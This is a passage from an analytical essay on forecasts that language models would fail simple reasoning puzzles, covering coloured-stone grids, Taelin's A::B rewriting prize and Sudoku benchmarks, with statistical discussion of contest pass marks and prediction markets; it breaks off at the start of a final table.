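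The last puzzle takes more thought. A 4 by 4 grid must contain at least one black stone, every diagonal step from a black stone must lead to another black stone, and no stone may touch one of its own colour horizontally or vertically. One black stone forces its diagonal neighbours to be black, then theirs, until black covers half the grid in a chessboard pattern. The other half can't contain any black, but otherwise its colours are free. The answer from o1 has exactly this form:

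```
K R K G
B K Y K
K W K R
G K B K
```

The other five grids that Taylor marked correct also satisfy their rules.

### The puzzle about alternating colours

The one failure came from a 4 by 4 grid in which the four centre stones had to have the same colour and the colours had to "alternate" around the edge. These are o1's two answers, followed by a grid that satisfies a stricter reading:

```
First answer    Second answer    Two colours only
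R G B Y         R G R G          R G R G
K K K W         K K K B          G K K R
W K K K         W K K Y          R K K G
Y B G R         K W Y B          G R G R
```

Clockwise from the top left, the edge of the first answer is red, green, blue, yellow, white and black, then the same six colours again. Taylor said this wasn't exactly what she had asked for, defined "alternate" more precisely and tried again. The edge of the second answer alternates red and green for four stones, then blue and yellow, then white and black. She marked this answer as a failure. Presumably she wanted two colours to alternate all the way round, as in the grid on the right.

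In ordinary English, "the colours alternate" can also mean that no colour comes twice in a row, and both of o1's answers satisfy that. Another of Taylor's puzzles asked for a 4 by 4 grid where no colour appears twice in a row around the edge. Taylor marked o1's answer to that puzzle correct, and it has the same stones in all twelve edge positions as o1's first answer here. So the model could produce the pattern, and the first rejection was about the meaning of "alternate".

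A lenient judge could therefore have given o1 eight out of eight. The extra point made no difference to this forecast, since Taylor's threshold was four, but if the judge had been choosing between three and four, the meaning of one word would have decided who was right. Rewording a puzzle after seeing the answer also gives the model a second attempt, and the new wording may hint at what was wrong. Taylor could have avoided the problem by writing a short checking program before the test, because she would then have had to decide what "alternate" meant. If a puzzle still turns out to be ambiguous, the cleanest remedy is to replace it with a spare held-out one.

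### What eight puzzles can establish

o1's score of seven out of eight is enough to settle Taylor's forecast. It is unlikely to be luck, since a model that solved half of such puzzles would do that well only about 3.5% of the time. But o1's true success rate could still be 70% or 95%, and with one run per puzzle, we can't tell whether it would solve the same grid again. Taylor also chose all the puzzles herself, so the score applies to her idea of a simple grid. o1 did far better than ChatGPT's earlier one in three, but measuring the improvement would have required running an older model on the same eight puzzles.

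Holding the problems back was a good but imperfect safeguard. One puzzle had been in the open discussion, and Taylor had already typed three held-out ones into ChatGPT, so OpenAI had received them. o1 probably had not learned their answers, but a stricter test would use problems that no developer's system has processed. Holding back eight particular grids also cannot show that a model never trained on similar puzzles, though the forecasts allowed such training. Taylor then published all eight puzzles with o1's answers in a comment about o1, so anyone repeating the test on a later model needs new ones.

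Christiano's 4 by 4 grid was not among the eight. Since he had offered to accept similar puzzles in its place, the 70% forecast can reasonably be counted as a success, though nobody reported the exact test it described.

### Could Taylor still have found a hard task?

The eight puzzles don't test Christiano's 50% forecast, which was about whether Taylor could find a new task after an hour of experimenting with the latest model. She had written the puzzles when GPT-4 was the leading model, and she didn't report trying to find a new task this way.

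Other evidence suggests that she could have, at least if the task didn't need to be a grid. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks, written so that people without special knowledge do better than models. Nine people averaged 83.7%, while the preview version of o1 scored 41.7% and the full version 40.1% at its high setting. Each model's score is its average over five attempts at every question, according to *SimpleBench*, a description of the test by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. With a gap of more than 40 points, there must have been plenty of questions that people usually got right and o1 usually got wrong, and Taylor needed only one. Christiano would reply that he meant "a task like this", and that a trick question isn't much like a grid of stones.

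Taylor's forecast about "something nearby" has the same weakness. In *2025 in AI predictions* she grades it as false and says she underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. A strict judge would first have to define how near a task must be. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, explains that researchers use the term "jagged intelligence" for the irregular boundary between what AI can and can't do. If the boundary is irregular, a small change to a solved task may well produce an unsolved one, so "nearby" gives little guidance on where to look.

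Traders have bet on a broader version of the question in Manifold's *Will there be any text-based task that most humans can solve*, a play-money market on whether the top models would still fail at such a task at the end of 2024. The market's price serves as a probability. To try to make the comparison fair, its creator lets people train for an hour with an expert and then use only pen and paper. A model gets the best prompt anyone can find, which may include a full algorithm, but no code interpreter or web access. The creator had in mind a test that gives each person five problems, with 15 minutes for each. The task counts as solvable by most humans if at least half of the people solve three or more. A model also has to solve three out of five.

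One trader objected to the last rule. His company had tried to use a language model to interpret date ranges, but gave up because the model was right at most 80% of the time. The company needed 99%, which he was confident an average person could reach with clear instructions. The creator had already said that a task can include its own accuracy requirement, such as solving ten out of ten easy Sudokus correctly. That would meet the objection, but it also makes the market much easier to win for those betting on human superiority, because they can turn any task that a model does fairly well into one that it usually fails, as long as most humans still pass.

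The market was hard to settle because a "yes" requires a task that no model can do with any prompt, which failed attempts can never quite prove, while a "no" requires a model that can do every task most people can, and nobody can try them all. The creator admitted that a statistical study was unlikely and relied on examples and the spirit of the rules. In April 2025 the market was still open, at 95%. Manifold's *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, which has the same rules but runs to the end of 2026, stood at 64% in September 2025. Only about 35 people had traded in each market, so the prices are weak evidence.

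Richard Ngo had predicted that before 2026 models would beat humans at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. A related Manifold market, *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, did resolve, with its creator judging the answer to be "no" in January 2026. One trader had pointed out that the main difficulty for Ngo was that a claim about "any task" depends on a model's worst result, while benchmark scores are usually averages over many tasks. Christiano's 50% forecast has the same form, but its limit of one person and one hour makes it less demanding.

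### Easy questions in 2026

A widely shared question from early 2026 shows how strict the condition "no model can" is. Mediafax's *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială*, a Romanian news report, describes a test of 53 models on whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash the car. On the first run, 42 recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the 11 that recommended driving, so the question wouldn't count for the Manifold market. Two of the 11 gave a bizarre argument, that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes more than the short drive, but a judge who looked only at the final answer would have passed them.

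Average scores on simple questions have caught up with the human baseline. On SimpleBench, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in November 2025, and Mikhail Doroshenko reported 81.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, gives 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro in September, but marks these figures as unverified. The human baseline comes from nine people who answered only 25 questions each, too few to show that a three-point lead over them is real.

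The strongest sign that Taylor's kind of search could still succeed comes from Humanity's First Exam, a test that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. It has 544 elementary questions on tasks such as counting, comparing and following directions. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that they are grouped into 136 families, each with one question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. This comes close to testing Taylor's idea that a model may solve one prompt and fail a similar one. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes the exam as a test of the gap between usually being right and always being right.

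OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score, 92.4%, so a person searching for an hour could probably still find an easy question that the best model sometimes gets wrong. This doesn't settle the Manifold market for 2026, because some of the questions use images, and another model or a better prompt might succeed where GPT-6.2 Astra failed.

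## The A::B rewriting puzzle and the $10,000 prize

Taylor's forecast about the coloured stones ran to the end of 2024. In April of that year, the programmer Victor Taelin predicted that no GPT, however large, would ever solve a certain four-rule puzzle. Within days he offered $10,000 to anyone who could prove him wrong.

The puzzle's name is A::B, and Taelin's *GPTs dumb* presents it as a ready-made prompt for a language model. It has four symbols: A#, #A, B# and #B. (Taelin calls them tokens, but "symbols" avoids confusion with the tokens that a language model reads.) Whenever two neighbours have their # signs facing each other, a rule applies:

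```
A# #A   becomes   nothing
B# #B   becomes   nothing
A# #B   becomes   #B A#
B# #A   becomes   #A B#
```

In other words, facing symbols cancel if they have the same letter and swap places if they don't. To compute a string, one applies the rules until no two neighbours face each other. Taelin's example takes three steps:

```
B# A# #B #A B#     A# and #B swap
B# #B A# #A B#     B# and #B cancel
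A# #A B#           A# and #A cancel
B#                 finished
```

Each symbol has only one #, so it can face only one neighbour at a time, and rewriting one pair never disturbs another. The order of rewriting therefore affects neither the result nor the number of steps, which makes answers easy to check with a program.

The maximum number of steps also follows from the rules. A symbol with its # on the right can only move right, and a symbol with its # on the left can only move left. When two of them meet, they either vanish or swap places, so each pair meets at most once. A string with r right-movers and l left-movers therefore takes at most r × l steps. This limit is highest when half the symbols move each way, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 steps for 12 symbols and 10 × 10 = 100 for 20. Six A# followed by six #B takes the full 36, because every A# has to swap with every #B.

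Most strings take far fewer steps because symbols that cancel early don't interact with the rest. If each symbol is equally likely, the average is about 6.3 steps for 12 symbols, close to the 6 that Taelin gives, and only about 13 for 20 symbols.

A shortcut also avoids the individual steps. Every swap involves one A and one B, so the As stay in order relative to each other, and so do the Bs. One can therefore treat A# as an opening bracket and #A as a closing bracket, cross out the matching pairs, and do the same with the Bs. The answer is the remaining tokens, with the left-movers before the right-movers and each group in its original order. In the string from Taelin's original post, A# B# B# #A B# #A #B, the first A# cancels with the first #A and the last B# cancels with #B, so the answer is #A B# B#. Applying the rules one at a time takes seven steps.

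### What Taelin claimed

A Manifold market, *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently*, reproduces Taelin's original post. He wrote that most children could learn and solve the puzzle in a minute, that all existing AIs failed miserably, and that this proved GPTs had no reasoning ability outside their training data. He recommended the prompt to anyone trying to explain why GPTs would never reach artificial general intelligence.

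Taelin made a stronger argument in the questions and answers he added to *A::B Prompting Challenge*, the page with the prize rules. By "GPT" he meant any transformer, the kind of neural network that most large language models use, so Anthropic's Claude models counted too. He argued that specific limitations prevent transformers from carrying out long symbolic manipulations, in which a rule must be applied exactly many times in a row, and that making them larger would not help. He said that learning new concepts and proving hard theorems, which can take people years of continuous work, both require this kind of long reasoning. He concluded that transformers would never do either, although a different design might.

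This makes two claims, and A::B can test only one of them. The prompt states the rules and works through an example, so a model only has to follow a given procedure. Solving long strings would refute the claim about long manipulations but leave open whether a model can develop new concepts. The reverse is less certain than Taelin assumed. Someone who noticed the bracket shortcut could solve a long string with very little manipulation, and mathematicians often make progress by finding such shortcuts.

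The comparison with children was also untested. Taelin pointed out that schools teach long division in third grade, and that the human calculators of the Mathematical Tables Project multiplied 20-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. But those calculators were practised workers, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how an average child would do on an unfamiliar puzzle.

### From 7 symbols to 12

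The string in the original post had seven symbols, but the prize was for strings of 12. Some people accused Taelin of moving the goalposts.

He replied that the seven-symbol string was only an example and that it hadn't occurred to him that people would take it as the challenge. He apologized, called his original statement "absolutely wrong", and accepted that GPTs could obviously solve seven-symbol instances. He said these made a poor test because there are only 4^7 = 16,384 of them, so all the solutions could fit in a prompt, though they wouldn't fit in the 8,000-token prompt that his rules allowed. By comparison, there are about 16.8 million strings of 12 symbols. In "GPTs dumb" he replaced the seven-symbol string with a placeholder to make clear that he meant the puzzle in general.

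The critics had read the post correctly. In it, Taelin told people to show others "this prompt" and wrote that a model trained at enormous expense would still be unable to solve "this task". But his reading makes more sense as a claim about ability, because a model can get one published string right by luck or from memory. He also announced the change and wrote exact rules for the new version before judging entries. Changing the length after somebody had met those rules would have been much worse.

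He said he chose 12 symbols to make a solution possible, and he was not confident that nobody would win. But a win would not show that GPTs could solve the puzzle in general, and he still maintained that no GPT would ever solve it with 20 symbols without a code interpreter. He argued that a dedicated person could do so almost every time, since it takes at most 100 operations.

This remaining claim is more specific than the original one, but the figure of 100 steps is misleading. A random 20-symbol string takes about 13 steps, while the prize allowed 12-symbol strings that took up to 24. A model that could solve the harder prize instances could therefore already carry out longer computations than a typical 20-symbol string requires, although the longer string has more symbols to keep track of. A fair test of "long symbolic manipulation" would set a minimum number of steps, for example by using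 only 20-symbol strings that take at least 60.

### The rules of the prize

The prize rules settled nearly everything that the original post had left open:

- Entrants could choose any public model released before the challenge, as long as it was a transformer. Taelin recommended two versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, at temperature zero.
- The entrant's prompt could contain anything, including papers, program code and worked examples, up to 8,000 tokens.
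- The model had to produce its solution in a single answer of at most 32,000 tokens, including all its working.
- The model could not run code or use the internet, and nobody could train it on the puzzle.
- A prompt won if it solved at least 45 of 50 random instances.

An answer that ran out of tokens counted as a miss. The 32,000-token limit left ample room to write out the whole string after every step, even at several tokens per symbol. This takes 36 × 12 = 432 symbols in the worst 12-symbol case and 2,000 in the worst 20-symbol case. But some models had much lower limits. One entrant's prompt later solved 8 of 12 instances, got one wrong, and failed the other three only because the model reached its limit of 4,096 tokens.

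Taelin also had to stop entrants from copying each other, so he had them post a hash of their prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it doesn't reveal the text. After the deadline they published their prompts, and anyone could recompute the hashes to confirm that nothing had changed. The earliest hash whose prompt passed would win. One extra blank line produces a completely different hash, which caused confusion when people began checking the entries.

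### How entrants made it work

Smol AI's newsletter summary, *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, reports that the best models at first succeeded only about 10% of the time. Within 48 hours, the community had raised the success rate above 90%. Taelin declared the challenge beaten and named the winner as Bob, who posts on X as futuristfrog.

A trader in the GPT-5 market wrote that the puzzle had been solved "with Opus", presumably Claude 3 Opus. Another trader, who had looked at the solution, called it "comically long and verbose" for such a simple problem. The length fits the rules, which encouraged having the model write out every small step.

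Since the rules excluded new models and further training, the jump from 10% to over 90% must have come mainly from better prompts. This is the clearest evidence against Taelin's original post. The models could already apply four unfamiliar rules accurately, at least on strings of this length, but they needed a better prompt than the plain one to do it. This doesn't refute his broader claim about long manipulations, because 24 steps isn't very long.

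Entrants and onlookers tried several ways of helping the models, including replacing the symbols. The trader who tried this suspected that the tokenizer was part of the problem, since it may split a symbol like A# into pieces. With the four symbols changed to A, B, C and D and a few extra instructions, GPT-4 made one mistake, in the second step, and ended up with one symbol too many.

One commenter presented the puzzle as a computer program, using a prompt in which the model plays a Linux terminal running a Python script. The script calls a nonexistent library named "ai" to pick a facing pair and apply the right rule. The model has to supply these results itself, and a sample run shows it the format. The rules allowed code in the prompt as long as nothing executed it. The commenter wrote the prompt in ten minutes and tried it only on the Mixtral models, which failed. They often rewrote pairs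 that don't face each other, such as A# A#.

A third approach is to check the work. Reshetnikov (2024) published a text in which Claude 3 Opus discusses its own repeated failures at A::B. A model's account of why it failed is poor evidence of the real cause, but one check suggested in the text is sound. Each rule removes either no symbols or two, so a string's length stays even or stays odd. Checking this would have caught GPT-4's extra symbol, but it would miss an invalid deletion of A# A#, which also removes two symbols. A better check is to track the number of A# minus the number of #A, and the number of B# minus the number of #B, because no rule changes either difference.

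### The second contest

Taelin then offered $2,500 for the cheapest solution among the prompts submitted by the deadline. Entrants had to run his test program on 12 instances of increasing difficulty, get at least 10 right and report the cost.

The winner, who used the name choltha, had adapted a prompt by another participant, aniemerg, and said it was essentially aniemerg's work. The 12 runs on Claude 3 used 108,128 input tokens and 15,211 output tokens and cost $2.76. That is about 9,000 input tokens per run, more than the 8,000 the original rules allowed for a prompt. But different models' tokenizers count the same text differently, and the rules didn't specify which tokenizer applied.

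The choice of model still mattered. Choltha had worked hard on prompts for Claude 3 Sonnet, a cheaper model, but the model only sometimes solved an instance and never reached 10 of 12.

Another entrant, ismellpillows, reported 11 of 12 with GPT-4 for $1.85, a third less than the winning entry. Choltha replied that this result had come after the deadline. Ismellpillows had posted the hash five days earlier and understood the deadline to apply to prompts, not test runs. That was the better reading of the wording ismellpillows quoted, which referred to prompts "submitted by Wednesday", provided that the hash and the reported score were correct. The hash proved that nobody had improved the prompt after the deadline, so a late test gave little advantage. But entrants had also been asked, in a separate notice, to reveal their prompts by a certain time. Taelin had already congratulated choltha,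 and ismellpillows let the matter drop.

Even the ban on running code proved hard to follow. One entrant was puzzled that a prompt worked in ChatGPT but failed in the official test. The first string he had tried was already in its final form, so the right answer was to copy it. When he tried a harder one, ChatGPT appeared to have used its code interpreter, which he hadn't known was against the rules.

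### What 10 of 12 and 45 of 50 prove

The two contests had very different pass marks, and not only because 10 of 12 is 83% rather than 90%. Suppose a prompt has the same success rate p on every instance and the results are independent. The chance of at least 10 successes in 12 is then

66 p^10 (1 − p)² + 12 p^11 (1 − p) + p^12,

where 66 and 12 are the numbers of ways to choose which two instances, or which one, the model gets wrong. With p = 0.8, the three terms are 28.3%, 20.6% and 6.9%, or about 56% together. The same calculation for 45 of 50 has six terms and gives about 5%.

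| True success rate | Chance of passing 10 of 12 | Chance of passing 45 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 56% | 5% |
| 90% | 89% | 62% |
| 95% | 98% | 96% |

A prompt that works 80% of the time passes the second contest more often than not, so a pass is weak evidence that a prompt works 90% of the time. The 50-instance test is much better at rejecting such prompts, but a prompt that works exactly 90% of the time, the standard Taelin advertised, would still fail it 38% of the time. Reliably distinguishing a rate just below 90% from one just above it would take a very large number of instances, whatever the pass mark.

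People could submit as many entries as they liked, which also raised the chance that one would pass by luck. If 20 prompts with a true success rate of 80% took the 50-instance test, each on its own random instances, the chance that at least one passed would be about 63%. Testing the apparent winner again on 50 new instances would solve most of this problem, because a prompt with that success rate has only about a 0.2% chance of passing twice.

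These figures assume that all instances were equally hard, but they weren't. The prompt that ran into the 4,096-token limit would probably have failed on the longest strings every time. For a prompt like that, the score depends mostly on the mix of easy and hard instances, and less on luck.

### A bet on the plain prompt

The GPT-5 market is about the same puzzle as the prize and quotes the same post, but its question is quite different.

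| Version | Length | Prompt | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | 7 symbols in the example | Taelin's | None |
| $10,000 prize | 12 symbols | Anything up to 8,000 tokens | 45 of 50 |
| $2,500 contest | 12 symbols | Any prompt submitted in time | 10 of 12, at the lowest cost |
| GPT-5 market | At least 20 symbols | Taelin's, with only the string changed | "Good consistency", in the creator's judgment |

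The market does not allow external tools. If GPT-5 had a built-in code interpreter that users couldn't turn off, the market would be void and traders would get their stakes back. It would also be void if OpenAI released no model under that name before 2030.

Taelin's prize was a bet that no prompt would work, so a single winning entry was enough to beat him. He also stood to lose money if he was wrong and gain none if he was right. The offer is therefore weak evidence of how likely he thought a win was.

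In the market, nobody can help the model. For the same model, strings and pass mark, the best possible prompt is at least as likely to succeed as the plain prompt, because the plain prompt is one of the options. A forecaster who put 79% on the plain prompt should therefore have put at least 79% on some prompt working.

Traders disagreed about how strongly the prize-winning solution suggested that GPT-5 would solve the puzzle. One bought "yes" shares, reasoning that GPT-5 could probably solve it because Opus had. Another replied that Opus had needed a specially engineered prompt, and that they would be surprised if GPT-5 were so much better that it needed only the puzzle's description and one example.

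That was a reasonable objection, but it depended on all the improvement coming from greater skill at the puzzle. Engineered prompts work largely by making the model take small steps and check them. Reasoning models do this without being asked, so they would probably write long solutions even with the plain prompt. As far as is publicly known, they are still transformers, so Taelin's claim applies to them.

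Traders in *Will GPT-5 be able to solve A::B system puzzles consistently* put the chance of a "yes" at 78 to 79%. The void clause probably did not apply, because Srivastava and colleagues tested GPT-5 without tools. But the rules don't specify the reasoning setting, which can change a model's score enormously, as it did for GPT-5.2 on Waugh's logic puzzles. They also don't set a number for "good consistency". Someone who tested GPT-5 on five strings at a low setting could have reached a different verdict from someone who tested it on 50 at the highest.

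It is unclear how the market resolved, or how often GPT-5 or any later model solves 20-symbol strings. Other results suggest that frontier models should be able to solve a typical one, which takes 13 swaps or cancellations. By 2026, they got more than half of 8-digit multiplications right, and each of those takes 64 one-digit products plus additions. The rare strings that take close to 100 steps are harder, because a single uncorrected error at any step can make the answer wrong.

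## Sudoku: one name for puzzles of very different difficulty

In 2023, traders on Manifold bet on whether anyone would find a prompt that let GPT-4 solve easy Sudoku puzzles. As with Taelin's prize, people could write their own prompt, but here it could extend over a whole conversation. The creator of a later market, *Will anyone prompt a GPT model to play "Colossal Cave Adventure" well*, copied this rule and explained it in more detail. An entrant writes introductory text and then a series of fixed turns, in which only the text printed by the game, a text adventure from 1976, may vary. A script should be able to pass the messages back and forth without a human taking part.

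In Sudoku, such a rule would allow the turn "Take the next empty cell, list the digits in its row, column and box, and say which digits are left", because the same words fit every grid. It would not allow "Look at row 7 again", because the person writing it has already worked out where to look. Even "Are you sure?" reveals an error if a person sends it only after mistakes. Someone who says "wrong, try again" after every wrong digit can lead a program that has no Sudoku rules built in to a correct solution. The program tries the digits from 1 to 9 in each empty cell until the person accepts one, which takes at most 450 tries for a grid with 50 empty cells.

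Allowing several turns still makes sense because GPT-4 did its working in its answers, and a full grid takes a lot of working. Fixed turns let the model continue and remind it of the method without telling it anything about the grid. The Colossal Cave rules also let each turn repeat simple facts that a player could get through ordinary commands, such as what the player is carrying. The Sudoku equivalent would be reprinting the grid with the model's own digits, including the wrong ones.

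However, a fixed series of turns can contain a complete algorithm, so a success might show only that GPT-4 can follow a Sudoku procedure accurately. It is unclear how the market resolved. GPT-4o later failed when it had to reply with only the 81 digits, but this is weak evidence of what the best prompt anyone could find would achieve.

The word "easy" needs a definition too. In a discussion of Manifold's market on tasks that most humans can do, one participant said that even easy Sudoku puzzles were in question and asked whether a model that solved half of a fresh set would count. The market's creator said it would, as long as people did no better.

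### Elimination and search

A completed 4 by 4 Sudoku can take only 288 forms, while a completed 9 by 9 one can take about 6.7 × 10^21. But size is only part of the difficulty. A blog post, *ChatGPT Fails to Solve the Sudoku*, contains this 9 by 9 grid from a magazine, which the blogger solved with some children in about ten minutes:

```
. . .  1 . .  6 . 9
. . .  . 9 .  . . 2
4 5 .  2 . .  3 7 1

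. . .  4 . .  2 1 5
1 . 6  5 . 2  9 . 8
2 4 5  . . 8  . . .

8 9 4  . . 1  . 6 7
3 . .  . 5 .  . . .
5 . 2  . . 7  . . .
```

Row 7 lacks 2, 3 and 5. Its last empty cell is in column 7, which already contains 2 and 3, so that cell must be 5. The first of the other two cells is in column 4, which already contains a 2, so it must be 3 and the other must be 2. A solver can fill all 45 empty cells by this kind of elimination, without guessing.

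In a harder grid, elimination can stop before the grid is full. Suppose that four of the empty cells have two candidates each, and that nothing else in the grid narrows them down:

| | Column 1 | Column 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 3 |
| Row 5 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |

A solver can guess that the bottom right cell is 3. Then the cell above it must be 1, and the cell to its left must be 2. The top left cell now shares a row with a 1 and a column with a 2, so it has no candidates left. The guess was wrong, so the solver has to take back all three digits and put 4 in the bottom right cell.

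Experienced solvers recognize this pattern and can skip the guess, but in the hardest grids a wrong guess may not lead to a contradiction until the solver has placed many more digits. A language model working in text then has to keep track of which digits depended on the guess. In March 2025, Sakana AI described a typical failure in which models placed digits that were consistent with their neighbours, reached a contradiction late, and then presented an almost correct grid or declared the puzzle unsolvable.

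The number of empty cells does not distinguish the two kinds of grid. Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026), in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用*, compared 100 handmade grids from the Japanese puzzle publisher Nikoli with Sudoku-Extreme, a collection chosen partly for how often a search program has to backtrack. Both sets average about 56 empty cells, but HRM, a small neural network trained specifically on Sudoku, solved 98% of the Nikoli grids and 55% of the Sudoku-Extreme grids. The sample forecast in the first section, which asked for grids with 50 empty cells, therefore left their difficulty largely unspecified. It should also have included how much backtracking a named solver needs.

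Difficulty for people also differs from difficulty for a model. Nikoli's puzzle makers design their grids around an idea that a person has to find, but on the grids it solved, HRM needed an average of only 3.3 internal steps for Nikoli's, compared with 5.6 for Sudoku-Extreme.

### Sudoku-Bench

Variants add rules to the usual ones, for example that the digits along an arrow must sum to the digit in the circle at its base. They make up 80 of the 100 puzzles in Sudoku-Bench, the test by Seely and colleagues at Sakana AI. Of these variants, 15 are 4 by 4, 15 are 6 by 6 and 50 are 9 by 9. The hosts of *Cracking the Cryptic*, a YouTube channel about solving such puzzles, picked the 9 by 9 variants. The other 20 puzzles in the test are difficult ordinary Sudokus from Nikoli, all 9 by 9.

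The multi-turn format resembles the fixed-turns rule, except that the first wrong digit ends the run, so every updated grid the model sees contains only correct digits. A script that only copied the model's digits could not guarantee this. The prompt shown in Sakana AI's *Sudoku Benchmark Run Details*, a log of o3-mini's attempts, also includes general tips, such as looking for digits that the rules force, and warns that a nearly empty grid may require advanced techniques. The tips are the same for every grid, so they would pass the 2023 rule.

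Sakana AI's first results, from March 2025, had a version of OpenAI's o3 solving about 5% of the puzzles, all of them among the simplest. No other model solved any. By May the best score was 14%. These are the numbers of puzzles that four models solved in the single-answer format:

| Model | 4 by 4 (of 15) | 6 by 6 (of 15) | 9 by 9 (of 70) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high setting | 11 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
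| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The overall percentage depends heavily on the mix of puzzle sizes. At its current solve rate for each size, o3-mini would score about 28%, twice its actual score, on a test with equal numbers of each size.

On *Sumthings*, one of the 6 by 6 puzzles it solved, Gemini combined deduction with search. Box borders divide each blue line into segments, and the segments of a line must have equal sums. On two of the lines, one segment has four different digits, which sum to at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and another has two, which sum to at most 5 + 6 = 11. The segments on each of these lines must therefore sum to 10 or 11. Gemini ruled out two of the four combinations and tried the other two until it found the solution.

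This worked because so few possibilities were left. *Ascension*, a 9 by 9 variant, starts with an empty grid, and its rules require five circled digits to increase from one circle to the next. The second circle must also be the sum of three digits. Seely and colleagues conclude that it must be 6, because the smallest possible sum is 1 + 2 + 3 and the three circles after it need 7, 8 and 9. An expert found this in about four and a half minutes and finished the puzzle in about 35. None of the models made any progress. Gemini understood the rules but soon resorted to guessing, and the grid had far too many possibilities for guessing to work.

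The models' most common failure was to give a wrong solution confidently. Some also answered that the puzzle lacked necessary information. An ordinary 9 by 9 Sudoku needs at least 17 starting digits to have a single solution, but variants often start with none. A model trained mostly on ordinary Sudokus might well treat such a variant as incomplete.

Sakana AI (2025) reported in November that GPT-5 had solved 33% of the puzzles, about twice the previous best, and was the first language model to solve a 9 by 9 "modern" Sudoku, the company's name for a variant. Only 30 puzzles in the test are smaller than 9 by 9, so at least three of the 33 that GPT-5 solved were 9 by 9. If GPT-5 was the first to solve a 9 by 9 variant, the two 9 by 9 puzzles that o3-mini solved in May were ordinary Sudokus.

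Generative AI Art's newsletter *GPT-5 just cracked Sudoku* dropped the word "modern" and claimed that GPT-5 was the first AI to solve a full 9 by 9 Sudoku. Sakana AI's own table from May contradicts this, and ordinary computer programs have solved such puzzles for decades.

Sudoku-Bench scores from 2025 probably understate what models could do in 2026. Of the 300 logic puzzles Waugh tested, GPT-5 solved 18 at its medium setting, GPT-5.1 solved 23 and GPT-5.2 solved 28. GPT-5.2 solved 81 at its highest setting.

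### Ordinary grids in the same period

Karasawa and Ichikawa found that models without tools scored very low even on ordinary Sudoku, despite having seen so much of it. On the 100 Nikoli grids, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved none in a single answer and 4% when it placed one digit at a time, averaging about five correct digits before its first mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2% in a single answer and none when it placed one digit at a time.

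These results are hard to reconcile with GPT-5's nine out of ten on normal and hard grids, reported in the first section. The Nikoli grids may be harder, and GPT-5 is a different model. The output limit also matters, since Karasawa and Ichikawa allowed at most 8,192 tokens per answer and GPT-5 used about 18,000 on a hard grid. But when they removed the limit for Gemini's single answers, most of which had run out of tokens, its score rose only from 0 to 2%, so the limit can't be the only cause. They mention switching on extended reasoning only for Gemini. Their paper had no peer review, and it is better evidence about Claude with little room to reason than about language models in general.

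Other results from this period seem to show the opposite. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a perfect score for GPT-5-nano and for GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download. Wizwand's *Sudoku Solving on Sudoku*, a ranking of published scores, lists both at 100% without giving the size of the grids. From the ranking alone, a reader can't tell whether GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, mastered the kind of puzzle that Claude failed to solve. A perfect score would be less impressive on 4 by 4 grids. According to *From Zero to Sudoku Hero*, a post by the AI chip maker Cerebras, the much smaller Qwen3-8B already solved every 4 by 4 puzzle in its test, while the company used further training to improve the model's accuracy on 9 by 9 puzzles.

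A ranking of methods can also change with difficulty. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) tests models on puzzles given as pictures, at three levels of difficulty. GPT-4o's success rate was 59% at the first level, 10% at the second and zero at the third. Two methods of training a small Qwen model gave nearly equal success rates at the first level (90% and 89%), but the second method did better at the third level (22%, compared with 9% for the first).

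Specialized neural networks such as HRM can do well on 9 by 9 grids. Logical Intelligence, a company that develops an alternative to language models, says its system solved 96.2% of hard grids in a public demonstration, though the company has an interest in that result. Neither result would settle a forecast about GPT models, which are not trained mainly on Sudoku.

### Writing a solver

A basic Sudoku program uses the same method as the guessing example worked by hand. It puts a digit that breaks no rule in an empty cell, moves on to the next, and goes back when a cell has no candidates left. It keeps track of which digits to remove when it goes back, and it can try a huge number of combinations. The owner of the magazine grid sent it to an online solver of this general kind and got the right answer immediately.

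A language model that can write and run such a program therefore needs a different ability, which is to express the rules in code. For ordinary Sudoku, this is a common exercise with many published solutions. Seely and colleagues consider ordinary grids and variants with familiar rules straightforward once a solver is available. Even *Ascension*, on which no model made progress in text, is easy with a solver. Seely and colleagues banned tools because a model could use a program to solve the puzzles without the insight they wanted to test.

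Some variants have rules that are hard to translate into code, perhaps because one must first work out a rat's path through a maze. Writing a solver for these variants is a real test of understanding. Seely and colleagues suggest a separate set of puzzles for testing this, which seems right because we could learn little about either ability from a mixed score.

A Manifold market, *When will LLMs be able to generate formal proof for sudoku solver?*, sets a stricter condition: the model must also state formally what a correct solver does and prove that its program meets this description, for example in Coq, a system that checks proofs mechanically. Such a proof would show that the solver works on every grid, which testing it on 1,000 grids can't do. In September 2024, traders gave a probability of 11% to 2024, 33% to 2025, 31% to 2026 and 24% to later years, but there were only four traders,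 so these numbers are little more than guesses.

### The date under each definition

| What "solves Sudoku" means | Evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
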